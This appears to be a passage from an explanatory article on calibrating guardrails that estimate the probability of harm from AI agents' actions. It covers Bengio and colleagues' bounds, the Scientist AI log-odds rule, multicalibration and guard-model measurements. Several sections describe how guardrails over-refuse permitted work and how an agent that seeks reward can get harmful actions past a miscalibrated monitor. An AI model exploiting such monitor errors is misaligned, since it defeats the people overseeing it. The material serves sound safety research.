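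This guarantee has a single chance of failure for a whole sequence of actions, whereas separate 95% bounds would each have their own. The observations don't have to be independent, so an agent may change its behavior as it learns. The paper also gives a simpler rule for independent observations, which is to use the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. In the example, the products are 0.0009, 0.0024 and 0.012, so the rule uses the third theory and the bound is 0.60. That bound is valid once there is enough data, but the theorem doesn't specify how much is enough.

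The condition on the prior is hard to meet. With δ at 0.05 and λ at 0.01, the true theory must start with a weight above 0.2. If it is one of 1,024 equally weighted theories, λ has to be below 0.00005. Some priors halve a theory's weight for every extra bit needed to write it down, so a true theory of 100 bits would start at about 10⁻³⁰. With a λ smaller than that, nearly any theory that the data don't flatly contradict counts as plausible. Nobody knows the true theory's starting weight, w, either, because nobody knows which theory is true.

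If the true theory is missing, the posterior may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a guardrail that considers only two theories, such as that the coin lands heads 60% of the time or that it does so 40% of the time. The evidence for one theory over the other then follows a random walk, so the guardrail will forever keep switching between being almost certain of the first and almost certain of the second. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to get a bound from partial theories, so that no single theory has to be right about everything.

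An upper bound on harm probability is easier to check against outcomes than a calibrated estimate. It is wrong only when it is too low, and the errors that matter are among allowed actions, whose outcomes the operator can see.

Those counts depend on the harms being recorded. The paper considers two theories that agree on everything except that one predicts when harm occurs and the other when somebody records it. While the recording works, no data can favor one over the other. With a small enough λ, both will probably still be in the plausible set when an action first threatens to corrupt the records. If such tampering is harm under the true theory, the bound for that action will be high, even if the other theory has a much larger weight.

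### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. Each of the ten arms has a known list of ten features, coded 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten 0s and 1s determines which features pay, so there are 1,024 possible theories, all with the same prior weight. An arm's average reward is the number of paying features it has, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a set limit, roughly the average reward expected from the best arm, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The arms that pay best are therefore the most dangerous, which the researchers meant to represent a conflict between profit and safety.

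An episode lasted up to 25 steps, and the agent favored arms with higher expected rewards. It could not choose an arm that the guardrail rejected, and if the guardrail rejected all ten, the episode ended. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails, at several thresholds:

| Probability of harm used | Result |
|---|---|
| The true one, which no real guardrail would know | Almost no explosions at low thresholds, many at 0.1 |
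| The posterior average | No explosions at low thresholds, frequent ones at higher thresholds, and generally less reward than with the true probability |
| The highest among plausible theories | Depends strongly on λ |
| The one from the rule for independent data | About as conservative as the plausible-theory bound with a small λ |

With λ near 0, the plausible set was large and the third guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With λ near 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the bound to the average. With 1,024 equally weighted theories, the guarantee also provides no assurance unless λ is below about 0.001, where the guardrail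 rejects nearly every action.

In a separate run without a guardrail or explosions, the researchers measured how often the bound was above the true harm probability. When λ was large, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large λ usually gave a bound that was too low, and the good overall figure came from less dangerous actions. A likely reason for the low bounds is that an arm this dangerous has an unusually high average reward, and until the agent has tried enough arms, most theories with substantial weight predict a more ordinary one. Operators testing a bound should therefore count failures separately among the most dangerous actions, because a bound that holds 95% of the time may fail mostly on those.

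### Risk that adds up over many actions

The guardrail with access to the true probabilities made no estimation errors, yet at a threshold of 0.1 it still allowed many explosions. If every action has a harm probability of 0.1, the probability of at least one harm in 25 steps is

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93.

Neither calibration nor a valid upper bound prevents this, because a per-action threshold does not limit how many actions the agent takes. Keeping the risk for the whole episode below 0.05 would require a threshold of about 0.002.

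Whether this is a problem depends on the harm. If every lost file is equally bad, the threshold F/(F + M) already gives the lowest expected total loss, which includes the 33 missed harms in the running example. A harm that must not happen even once needs a limit on the whole sequence. An operator who accepts a 1% chance of such a harm over 10,000 actions can allow an average probability of only one in a million per action. The operator could also keep a running sum of the bounds for all allowed actions and stop the agent when it reaches 0.01. Upper bounds suit this use because the probability of at least one harm is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities.

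### The log-odds rule of the Scientist AI guardrail

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the 2026 paper on the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues go back to the posterior average. Their predictor learns to approximate the posterior probability of any statement, so a theory with 2% of the weight has only 2% of the influence. The guardrail asks the predictor for two probabilities: that harm occurs if the system releases an answer, p₁, and that it occurs if the system abstains, p₀. It withholds the answer if

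ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) ≥ L,

where L is a fixed threshold. The left side is the rise in the log-odds of harm. A rise of 0.69 means that the odds double.

| p₀, if the system abstains | p₁, if it releases | Added probability | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.000001 | 0.69 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.000999 | 6.91 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.69 |

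With L at 0.5, the guardrail withholds an answer that raises the probability of harm from one in a million to two in a million, but releases one that raises it from 0.05 to 0.06. The second answer adds 10,000 times as much risk. An operator who wanted to minimize expected loss would compare the added probability, p₁ − p₀, with the loss from withholding divided by the loss from the harm. If those two losses are fixed, no value of L gives the same decisions as this comparison at every p₀. The log-odds rule makes most sense for a catastrophe with a very low background risk, where the operator can't quantify the loss but would object to any action that doubled the odds.

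The rule can be very strict even when the average probability of harm is low. For the deletion with three theories, that average is 0.0153. If the files have a 0.001 chance of being lost anyway, allowing the deletion raises the log-odds of harm by 2.7, so the guardrail refuses at any L up to 2.7.

The rule depends on an accurate ratio between the two forecasts. Suppose the true probabilities are one and two in a million. If both forecasts are ten times too high, at 0.00001 and 0.00002, the rise is still 0.69 and the decision doesn't change. But if the predictor gives one in a million for both, the guardrail releases the answer. That error is far too small to show up in an ECE. To detect a doubling from one in a million with 80% probability, an evaluator would need outcomes from nearly 20 million releases and as many abstentions.

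A floor on probabilities can also hide such a doubling. To avoid infinite log-odds, the paper replaces any probability below a small floor with the floor itself. If the floor is one in 100,000, then one in a million and two in a million both become one in 100,000, so the rise is zero and the guardrail releases the answer. An operator therefore has to set the floor well below the background risk of the harm in question.

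Small rises also accumulate. If L is slightly above 0.69, each release may double the odds, and twenty doublings take a risk of one in a million to about one half. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a separate limit on the total rise over a whole deployment, compared with a system that always abstains. They note that the rule for single releases doesn't ensure that the system stays within this limit, so somebody has to check or assume that it does. They mention dividing the total among the releases as one option. If rises simply add and the total is 0.69 for 1,000 releases, each may raise the odds by only about 0.07%, and the two forecasts would have to be that accurate relative to each other.

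The comparison also assumes that abstaining is the safe option. Bengio and colleagues note that the threshold needs a separate analysis when abstaining carries its own risks, and that an agent needs a conservative action to fall back on.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A released estimate can alter the risk it describes. Suppose users copy their files only when the guardrail shows a risk of at least 0.05, and copying cuts the risk of loss from 0.10 to 0.01. Estimates of 0.10 and 0.01 are then both wrong once users have seen them. The Scientist AI paper requires prediction consistency, meaning that the released number must equal the predictor's own forecast given that the system releases that number. No number qualifies in this example, and the paper would have the surrounding software release one that comes close. The closest is 0.05, which is off by 0.04.

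In other cases, more than one forecast would be accurate once published. A forecast of a bank run might be right at either 0.05 or 0.90, because publishing the higher number would cause the run. The software may then choose the safer forecast, using criteria that people can inspect. A guardrail that shows its estimates to users therefore has to be calibrated to the risk after they have reacted.

### Epistemic caution and decisions with a margin

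The Scientist AI paper doesn't require the predictor to be calibrated against outcomes. It asks that the predictor's estimate p be close to p*, the exact posterior probability given the data, and that it rarely be confident when p* is not. For a level ρ between 0 and 1, the predictor fails on a question if

- p < ρ/2 although p* > ρ, or
- p > 1 − ρ/2 although p* < 1 − ρ.

The predictor has epistemic caution if, for every ρ, the share of failures among the questions it receives in deployment approaches zero as training compute increases.

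At ρ = 0.1, an estimate below 0.05 is a failure if the exact probability is above 0.1. An underestimate by a factor of two or less is never a failure at any ρ. If group B's estimate is 0.04 and the exact probability is 0.08, the predictor passes, although at t = 0.05 the guardrail wrongly allows the action, with a regret of 360. Epistemic caution does even less to prevent needless refusals. A predictor that answered 0.5 to every question would never be confident and so would never fail, but at a threshold of 0.05 its guardrail would refuse everything. Epistemic caution is useful only together with the paper's other requirement, that estimates approach the exact posterior.

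The proof also follows from that requirement. Whenever the predictor fails at level ρ, its estimate is off by more than ρ/2. Bengio and colleagues assume that large errors become rare as training continues, so failures must too. For a threshold of 0.001, the relevant ρ is about 0.002, so errors would have to be below 0.001 on nearly all questions. Bengio and colleagues also warn that the result only concerns the share of questions on which the predictor fails. Some rare questions may still get overconfident answers, much as a well-established scientific theory can fail under conditions that nobody had tested.

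If the operator knows that |p − p*| is at most e with high probability, then an estimate between l + e and h − e shows, with the same probability, that p* is between l and h. A guardrail needs only the upper bound, so it can apply the safety margin described earlier and allow the action if p is below t − e. The paper also describes a way to assess the error directly. Given the data, the statement "the posterior probability of harm is below 0.05" is either true or false, so the predictor can estimate the probability that it is true. A guardrail might estimate a harm probability of 0.03 but assign only a 70% probability to a full calculation giving less than 0.05. The remaining 30% reflects limited computation, and an operator could require 99% before allowing the action. Quantifying this kind of uncertainty reliably is still future work.

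### Mistakes outside the safety argument

The main theorem of the Scientist AI paper concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than the total limit even with the guardrail in place. Bengio and colleagues argue that this chance is small because such a harm would take many wrong safety judgments that fit together, or very large ones, and training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. Their example is a chatbot that damages the mental health of 100 users over 100 critical turns each, which would take 10,000 errors. If 1% of otherwise comparable predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

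The theorem doesn't assume independence, which is only an illustration. Independence would be a poor assumption for a guardrail, since a single false belief about backups could make thousands of deletions look safe at once. The theorem uses the actual share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training loss. The paper argues that this share is small but does not measure it.

This argument doesn't cover most of the errors that matter for an ordinary guardrail. The paper excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to too little data or computation. For example, when the guardrail underestimates group B, 24 more files are lost than forecast, without any coordination. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also excludes "one-off honest mistakes", deliberate misuse, and larger agentic systems built on the predictor. In the same announcement, LawZero's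 Iulian Serban calls the Scientist AI the ideal solution for monitoring and guarding frontier systems. The theorem supports that claim only with regard to hidden goals, and finding out how many harmful actions such a guardrail would miss requires measurement.

The theorem also doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal. Safety is defined relative to the posterior, so if nothing in the data suggests that a backup service has stopped, an ideal predictor will give a low probability of loss and still count as safe. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, his 2024 post about the earlier paper, Bengio stresses that the estimates converge on the true posterior with more computation and don't need unlimited data. That helps when computation is the bottleneck, but not when the data lack evidence of the hazard.

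### What caution costs

The main argument for erring on the high side is that underestimates can be far worse than overestimates when the threshold is low. The plausible-theory bound also depends less on the prior than the average does, because it works with any prior that gives the true theory enough weight.

However, an operator who trusts the weights has no reason to use the bound. In the example with three theories, the expected loss, measured in needless refusals, is 0.29 for allowing the deletion and 0.98 for refusing it. Refusing becomes the better choice only if the theory that backups stopped months ago should have a weight of about 0.08 instead of 0.02. The case for the bound therefore depends on how wrong the weights might be, and here a fourfold error would be enough to justify refusing.

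A valid bound can also be useless. In the running example, multiplying every actual harm rate by ten gives a valid bound, but the guardrail then refuses group B as well, and the loss rises from 949 to 1,069. Multiplying by fifty also gives a valid bound, but it puts group A at the threshold, so the guardrail refuses all 10,000 actions and the loss rises to 9,889. Both bounds meet the same guarantee, so the guarantee can't be used to choose between them.

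Bengio and his co-authors list overcaution first among their open problems. Some simple theories may fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still treat harmless actions as harmful. A guardrail's refusals can prevent the evidence that would disprove such a theory. For example, if a theory predicts disaster whenever the agent deletes an archive, and the guardrail therefore blocks every deletion, no outcome will ever contradict the theory. Bengio and his co-authors suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behavior so that the data include safe examples of actions the guardrail would have refused, though this works only for actions the mentor is willing to try.

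Refusals can also cause harm. An agent that may not delete files, for example, may be unable to remove malware. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove a theorem about guardrails that check a language model's text against a fixed rule. If no algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the rule, and the model can produce any text, then a guardrail that blocks every forbidden text also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. The blocked texts might include warnings or remedies that people need. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens, and it concerns exact rules, not probabilities of harm. But the objection that refusals can cause harm applies to any guardrail that assumes refusing is harmless.

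Another objection is that conservative rules are easy to write once one has an oracle that computes the posterior, and that getting the oracle is the hard part. It might require solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to make a model report what it internally represents as true. Matt MacDermott, a co-author of the bandit paper, predicted this objection when he introduced the paper to readers of the Alignment Forum and LessWrong in 2024. He agreed with it, and described the ambition as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. The 2026 paper offers a partial answer. Its predictor would have to express its reasons as statements in ordinary language and give each a probability, so that people could inspect them. The paper concedes that beliefs the model can't put into words might still escape inspection.

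Finding the plausible theories is even harder. The bandit had 1,024 theories, few enough to check one by one. For a realistic guardrail, a neural network would have to search for the plausible theory that gives the highest probability of harm each time the agent proposed an action. If the search missed that theory, the bound would be too low. The guarantee assumes an exact maximum, and the paper leaves open how to correct for errors in an approximate one. This may be why the later design applies its threshold to the average, which is much easier to approximate.

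In an interview recorded in April 2026, Rob Wiblin raised the concern with Bengio that the Scientist AI may come too late to matter. Wiblin's summary adds that critics doubt it would be as technically solid in practice. Bengio replied that the stakes justify trying several approaches, even if this one isn't guaranteed to work. He added that a predictor without goals could be useful fairly soon by improving the guardrails companies already put around their agents.

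## Calibration within groups and for actions chosen by an agent

In the running example, the guardrail allows the 9,000 actions in group A, and 9 of them cause harm, as its estimate of 0.001 implies. But all 9 harms could come from just 10 actions of one recognizable kind, such as deletions on a server whose backups have stopped, which would then have an actual harm rate of 0.9. Refusing those 10 actions would prevent a loss of 171 from harm and add a loss of 1 from a needless refusal, so the total loss would fall from 949 to 779. The guardrail is still perfectly calibrated, and no post-processing of its estimates can separate the 10 actions from the other 8,990, because they all have the same estimate.

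Relying on an average like this is especially risky when an agent decides which actions to propose. If deletions on that server are the quickest way to finish a task, the agent may propose hundreds of them, and the average of 0.001 will no longer hold.

### Grouping loss

Let q be the actual probability that a particular action causes harm, given everything the guardrail could observe about it. The grouping loss at an estimate p is the variance of q among the actions that receive that estimate:

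GL(p) = average of (q − r(p))² over actions with estimate p.

It is zero if those actions are all equally risky. In group A, with 10 actions at 0.9 and the rest at zero, it is about 0.0009.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues use the term grouping regret for the part of the total regret that recalibration can't remove. It depends on how many actions have a q on the other side of t from r(p), so the variance alone doesn't determine it, but the variance does limit it. If r = r(p) is below t, the grouping regret per action is at least

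(F + M) × (GL − r(t − r)),

or zero if that is negative, and at most

½(F + M) × (√(GL + (t − r)²) − (t − r)).

For group A, these bounds come to 153 and 760 for all 9,000 actions, and the actual figure is 170.

The term r(t − r) is the largest variance in risk that a group can have while it is still right to allow every action. The variance is this large when every action has a risk of either zero or t. The term shrinks to zero as r approaches t, so differences in risk cause the most regret near the threshold. Suppose half the actions in each group have twice the average risk and the other half have none. In group A, the riskier half is at 0.002, and the guardrail should still allow it. In group B, the riskier half is at 0.08, and allowing those 300 actions has a regret of 180. Recalibration is enough when differences like these rarely cross the threshold. It typically recovers most of the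 loss when the actual rate is far from t and the estimate is on the wrong side of t.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested the theory on hate-speech detection, with six pre-trained models, 14 datasets and 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. They recalibrated the models with isotonic regression, a simple method that fits a rising curve to the outcomes. Their estimate of the miscalibration regret explained 88% of the variation in how much this improved decisions, while the ECE predicted the improvement very poorly. More elaborate recalibration methods did no better than isotonic regression. Improving decisions further required a correction that used the text as well as the model's probability estimate, such as retraining the model's last layer. Their estimate of the grouping regret explained about half the variation in this further gain, compared with a tenth or less for the Brier score and the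 usual calibration measures.

The further gains were usually larger than estimated. The researchers' estimate compares average outcomes between regions of the inputs, so it misses differences in risk within a region. One method of achieving these gains trained a second model on the inputs and the first model's estimates, and took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. A faster correction replaces each estimate with the actual rate among cases that share both the estimate and the region. It improved decisions less, and when harms are rare, many regions would contain no harmful examples.

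### Multicalibration

The groups an operator cares about usually overlap, unlike regions. For example, one action can be a deletion, affect a production server and happen at night. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration for such cases, out of concern about discrimination. A bank could assign everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. This estimate could be calibrated for the community as a whole and still lead the bank to deny loans to members who would repay.

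Estimates are multicalibrated for a chosen collection of groups if, for every group in the collection and every estimate p, the harm rate among the group's members with that estimate is close to p. The collection can be very large, for example every group defined by a combination of four attributes or by a small decision tree. It can't include every possible subset, because calibration on all of them would require knowing q for each action.

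The algorithm starts from any set of estimates. It looks for a group and an estimate at which the harm rate is off by more than a tolerance, corrects the estimate for those actions, and repeats until it finds no more. Suppose group B, estimated at 0.04, consists of four equal parts:

| Part of group B | Actions | Actual harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions on production servers | 150 | 0.10 |
| Deletions on test servers | 150 | 0.02 |
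| Other actions on production servers | 150 | 0.02 |
| Other actions on test servers | 150 | 0.02 |

The collection contains three groups: all actions, deletions, and actions on production servers. The harm rate among deletions is 0.06, so the algorithm raises their estimate to 0.06. The other 300 actions still have an estimate of 0.04 but a harm rate of 0.02, so it lowers their estimate to 0.02. Next it checks actions on production servers, where the 150 actions now estimated at 0.06 have a harm rate of 0.10, and it raises their estimate to 0.10. The deletions on test servers are still at 0.06, and it lowers their estimate to 0.02.

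All four estimates are now right. Correcting for deletions alone would have made the guardrail refuse 300 actions and saved 60. The full procedure makes it refuse only the 150 dangerous ones and saves 150. Recalibrating each group separately would not have worked, because either group's correction would have put a deletion on a production server at 0.06, which is too low. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) makes the same point about overlapping groups in general.

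The algorithm found production deletions, which nobody had listed as a group, because it checks each group separately at each estimate. But it can miss such combinations. If production deletions and test-server actions other than deletions both had a harm rate of 0.08, and the remaining two parts had a rate of zero, every listed group would have a rate of exactly 0.04. The estimates would already be multicalibrated, and the regret of 180 would remain. An operator who suspects that a combination matters should list it.

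The procedure ends after a limited number of corrections because each sufficiently large one brings the estimates closer to the actual probabilities. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) gives a version that moves the estimates by only a fifth of the tolerance at a time. Each correction changes the sets that the algorithm checks next, so if it keeps using the same sample, it may start to correct chance patterns. To keep the estimates from fitting the sample too closely, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a method from differential privacy and add a little noise to the answer to each check. They also proved that multicalibration sacrifices almost no accuracy.

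### Which groups a guardrail needs and what they cost

The first groups to check are types of action, since payments and deletions go wrong for different reasons and may have different thresholds. Each type of harm also needs its own estimate and its own outcomes, because an estimate of the chance of "some harm" can be right on average while it overstates data loss and understates financial loss. Relevant contexts are harder to list. For deletions, they might include the server, the state of the backups and the agent proposing the action. A subgroup has to be known before it can be checked, as with the brain-injury model that performed badly for patients with hypoxia.

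Suppose an operator distinguishes 20 types of action and 10 contexts, which gives 200 combinations. At a threshold of 0.05, the operator needs 60 harmless outcomes to be 95% confident that a single combination's harm rate is below the threshold, or 12,000 for all the combinations. To be 95% confident about all 200 at once, the operator needs 162 each, or about 32,000. The same joint confidence at a threshold of 0.001 takes about 1.7 million. Some combinations will be rarer than others, so the operator will wait longest for outcomes from those.

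Theoretical results are similar. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that learning estimates with a multicalibration error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ outcomes, up to logarithmic factors, if the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. Calibration alone takes 1/ε². With ε at 0.01, multicalibration takes about a million outcomes and calibration alone about 10,000. If the number of groups G is fixed, another method is to estimate a harm rate for each of the 2^G combinations of group membership, which takes about 2^G/ε² outcomes. At the same ε, this is about 80,000 outcomes for three groups, but about 10 million for ten, which is more than the general method needs.

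These error measures weight each group by its size, which is a serious drawback for a guardrail. The 10 dangerous deletions in group A add only 0.0009 to the error, so a guarantee of 0.01 doesn't cover them, and at ε = 0.0009, 1/ε³ is more than a billion. If the operator already suspects that server, a handful of outcomes is enough to check it, but searching a large collection of groups without knowing where the danger is takes many more.

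Checking whether a guardrail is multicalibrated can be harder than building one that is. Okoroafor proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that for some collections of groups an efficient algorithm can learn multicalibrated estimates, but no efficient algorithm can approximate the multicalibration error of given estimates. An auditor can instead measure swap multicalibration, a stricter version that allows a different group to be the worst one at each estimate. The auditor can compute this error efficiently whenever there is an efficient way to find the group that best fits a set of weighted data.

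### When the agent chooses

So far the mix of actions has stayed the same. Now suppose the operator installs a new agent, which proposes deletions on production servers ten times as often because they finish its tasks sooner. The guardrail was perfectly calibrated for the old agent and still estimates 0.04 for all of group B. It now gives that estimate to 1,950 actions, 159 of them harmful, so the actual rate has risen to 0.082. Allowing these actions loses 1,230 more than refusing them all. The rate would have reached the threshold even if the new agent had proposed production deletions only 1.8 times as often as the old one.

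The multicalibrated guardrail avoids this problem because it estimates 0.10 for production deletions and refuses them, however many the agent proposes. Estimates that are calibrated both within a group and outside it stay calibrated when the agent proposes actions from that group more or less often. Grouping loss makes it possible for the agent's selection of actions to cause miscalibration. An agent may also select actions using information the guardrail can't observe, and no choice of groups protects against that.

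An agent doesn't have to seek out errors for selection to matter. Suppose it considers 20 ways of doing a task, all with an actual probability of harm above t, and each has an independent 10% chance of receiving an estimate below t. The probability that at least one of them passes is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

An agent that seeks reward among the actions that pass will then carry out a harmful kind of action in 88% of such tasks, although the guardrail is wrong about only 10% of the candidates. With five candidates the figure is 41%, and with 50 it is over 99%. To keep it at 10% with 20 candidates, the guardrail could be wrong about only 0.5% of them. These figures assume that the guardrail's errors are independent. If all 20 estimates depend on the same belief about backups, the candidates will pass or fail together, and the 88% falls to 10%.

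### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed a closely related effect in decision analysis. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, which the online encyclopedia entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85. The disappointment shrinks as the true values get further apart, and this pattern held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation.

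Unbiased estimates can still be miscalibrated. Estimates are unbiased if, among options with the same true value, they average to that value. They are calibrated if, among options with the same estimate, the true values average to that estimate. If a guardrail's estimates are calibrated for the candidates an agent considers, and each candidate's estimate carries no information about the others, the agent can choose by estimate and the chosen action's true value will still match its estimate on average. Smith and Winkler propose using Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates for what the options are like in general.

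For a guardrail, earlier refusals are part of that information. Suppose 1% of tasks are dangerous, and each action the agent proposes in them has a 10% chance of passing. In the other 99%, each action has a 95% chance. In both kinds of task, the agent proposes actions until one passes. If the first action passes, the probability that the task is dangerous is 0.1%. If the guardrail refuses three actions and allows the fourth, the probability is 86%. A guardrail that evaluates every proposal from scratch ignores this evidence. The calculation again assumes independent errors, so the real change would be smaller.

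### Evidence on calibrated models under selection

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that a model can be accurate, stable and well calibrated on past data and still be far too optimistic about the decisions an optimizer selects with it. In the paper's simplest example, the outcome rises steadily with the size of a treatment, then drops to zero just before the maximum size. A straight line fits almost everywhere, but the optimizer picks the largest treatment, where the line predicts the best outcome and the actual outcome is zero.

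They also simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 places in the United States. They trained three kinds of model on 33,000 simulated refugees and used each to place 1,000 others where it predicted they were most likely to find work. They built the simulation so that no assignment could raise the expected employment rate, yet the models predicted gains of around 60%. Evaluating the assignments with models trained on resampled data only sometimes reduced the false gains. The problem appears to be common, since 53 of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from optimized decisions evaluated those decisions with a model's own predictions.

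An optimizer of this kind maximizes the model's estimates directly, whereas an agent behind a guardrail maximizes its reward and only needs the harm estimate to be below t. The agent therefore benefits from an underestimate only if the action is also rewarding. In the exploding-bandit experiment, the highest-reward arms were the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues measured how often their upper bound held there with an agent that chose arms at random, and the rate may be lower for an agent that seeks reward. One open problem they list is how to ensure that the agent has not learned to exploit errors in the risk estimator.

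The usual remedy in policy evaluation is to reweight real outcomes instead of relying on the model. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) evaluates a new policy on test data weighted to resemble what that policy would have produced. An operator could do the same before installing a new agent. If the new agent proposes production deletions ten times as often as the old one, each logged production deletion counts ten times, and group B's estimated harm rate is 0.082. But a few heavily weighted outcomes make the estimate noisy. In the refugee simulation, the reweighted estimates were unbiased but too variable to be much use. Actions that the old agent never took, or that the guardrail refused, have no outcomes to reweight.

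When a guardrail serves several agents, a single harm estimate may not be right for all of them. If one agent checks the backups before each deletion and another doesn't, deletions that look identical may have a harm rate of 0.02 for the first and 0.10 for the second. Each agent's actions then form a separate population. Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024) found in *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* that differences in calibration between groups within one population can be eliminated, but differences between populations fundamentally limit a predictor that has to serve them all. If the guardrail can identify the agent, it can treat each agent as another group to calibrate on.

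### Online calibration

The guarantees described earlier for a stream of actions hold even if an adversary chooses the outcomes, so they don't assume that future actions resemble past ones. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can keep the total error, which is the ECE times the number of rounds T, to the order of T^(2/3).

A simplified argument explains the exponent. Suppose the forecaster knows the probability that the adversary will cause harm in the next round and rounds it to one of K evenly spaced values. Rounding adds a total error of order T/K. Chance adds an error of about √(T/K) at each value, or √(TK) in all. The two totals are equal, at T^(2/3), when K is T^(1/3). A theorem from game theory shows that some randomized strategy does equally well without knowing the adversary's probabilities.

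*Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to lower the exponent below 2/3, though by an unspecified amount. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm with a similar guarantee. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives the first explicit exponent below 2/3, about 0.663. For 10,000 actions, ignoring constants, this lowers the bound from 464 to 449, which is still about four times the 111 harms in the running example.

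The distance from calibration has a better guarantee. Ji and Gu cite a deterministic method that keeps the total distance below 2√T + 1 for every sequence, which is 201 for 10,000 actions. But a guardrail that always estimated zero probability of harm would have a distance of 111, so it would meet the same guarantee while allowing every action. The bound rules out that guardrail only after about 33,000 actions, or 40 billion if one action in 100,000 were harmful.

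Besides needing the outcomes of refused actions, these guarantees have another condition that an operator may be unable to meet. To keep ECE low against an adversary, the guardrail must randomize its estimates, and the adversary must commit to each outcome before seeing the estimate for it. An agent that sees the estimates for 20 candidate actions before choosing one doesn't meet that condition, unless the guardrail also receives the outcomes that the other 19 would have had.

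Even when the conditions hold, the forecaster learns only from harms that have already happened. After the new agent arrives, the first 200 group B actions will contain about 16 harms instead of the 8 expected from the estimates. An operator can accept the extra harms if each is a lost file that takes a day to recreate. Online calibration offers no protection against a harm that must not happen even once, so the estimates have to be right for the agent's chosen actions before it takes them.

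## Measured calibration of guard models and methods of recalibrating them

Much of the evidence on how well real guardrails are calibrated comes from guard models, which are language models trained to label a prompt or response as safe or unsafe. The model answers with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", and its estimate p is the probability of "unsafe" divided by the combined probability of the two words. The usual cut-off is 0.5.

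### Nine guard models in 2024

In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks. For prompts, the average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.144 for WildGuard to 0.285 for the first version of Meta's Llama Guard. For responses, it ranged from 0.114 for MD-Judge to 0.280 for a classifier built for the HarmBench benchmark.

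Many of the models were overconfident. On WildGuardMix, one of the benchmarks, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most prompts a harm probability below 0.1 or above 0.9, and they were wrong more often than those probabilities implied. Most models missed harms more often than they refused harmless text. For example, Llama Guard 3 allowed 35% of the harmful prompts in WildGuardMix and refused 4% of the harmless ones. A lower threshold would catch more of the harmful prompts, but not those with probabilities close to zero.

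Calibration was worse for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The ECE for these prompts ranged from 0.349 to 0.693. WildGuard had the lowest ECE, but it was still 0.349 even though WildGuard classified the prompts well, with an F1 score of 0.928. (F1 combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of refusals that were right.) The ECE for responses also varied with the language model that wrote them. WildGuard's was 0.092 for responses from Qwen and 0.373 for responses from Koala, though some of that difference may be chance because there were only about 60 responses from each.

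Two small experiments suggest reasons for the errors. Llama Guard assigned a 24.5% probability of being unsafe to a blank prompt and 81.8% to the single word "unsafe". The prompt also affected how Llama Guard 3 classified the response. The average probability it assigned to a blank response being safe was 63% after a safe prompt and only 16% after an unsafe one.

These ECE figures are of little use for judging calibration at a threshold of 0.05. Liu and colleagues compare a model's accuracy with its confidence, which is p when the model answers "unsafe" and 1 − p when it answers "safe". Estimates of 0.04 and 0.96 therefore both count as 96% confidence, and their errors can cancel. Suppose group B in the running example, estimated at 0.04, has an actual harm rate of 0.08, so that "safe" is the right label for 92% of its 600 actions. Another 600 actions, estimated at 0.96 and all harmful, would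 bring the average accuracy to 96%. The ECE for these 1,200 actions would be zero, but allowing group B would still have a regret of 360. The study's bins are also one-fifteenth wide, so harm estimates just above and just below 0.05 fall into the same bin, along with all others below 0.067.

### Two guard models from 2026

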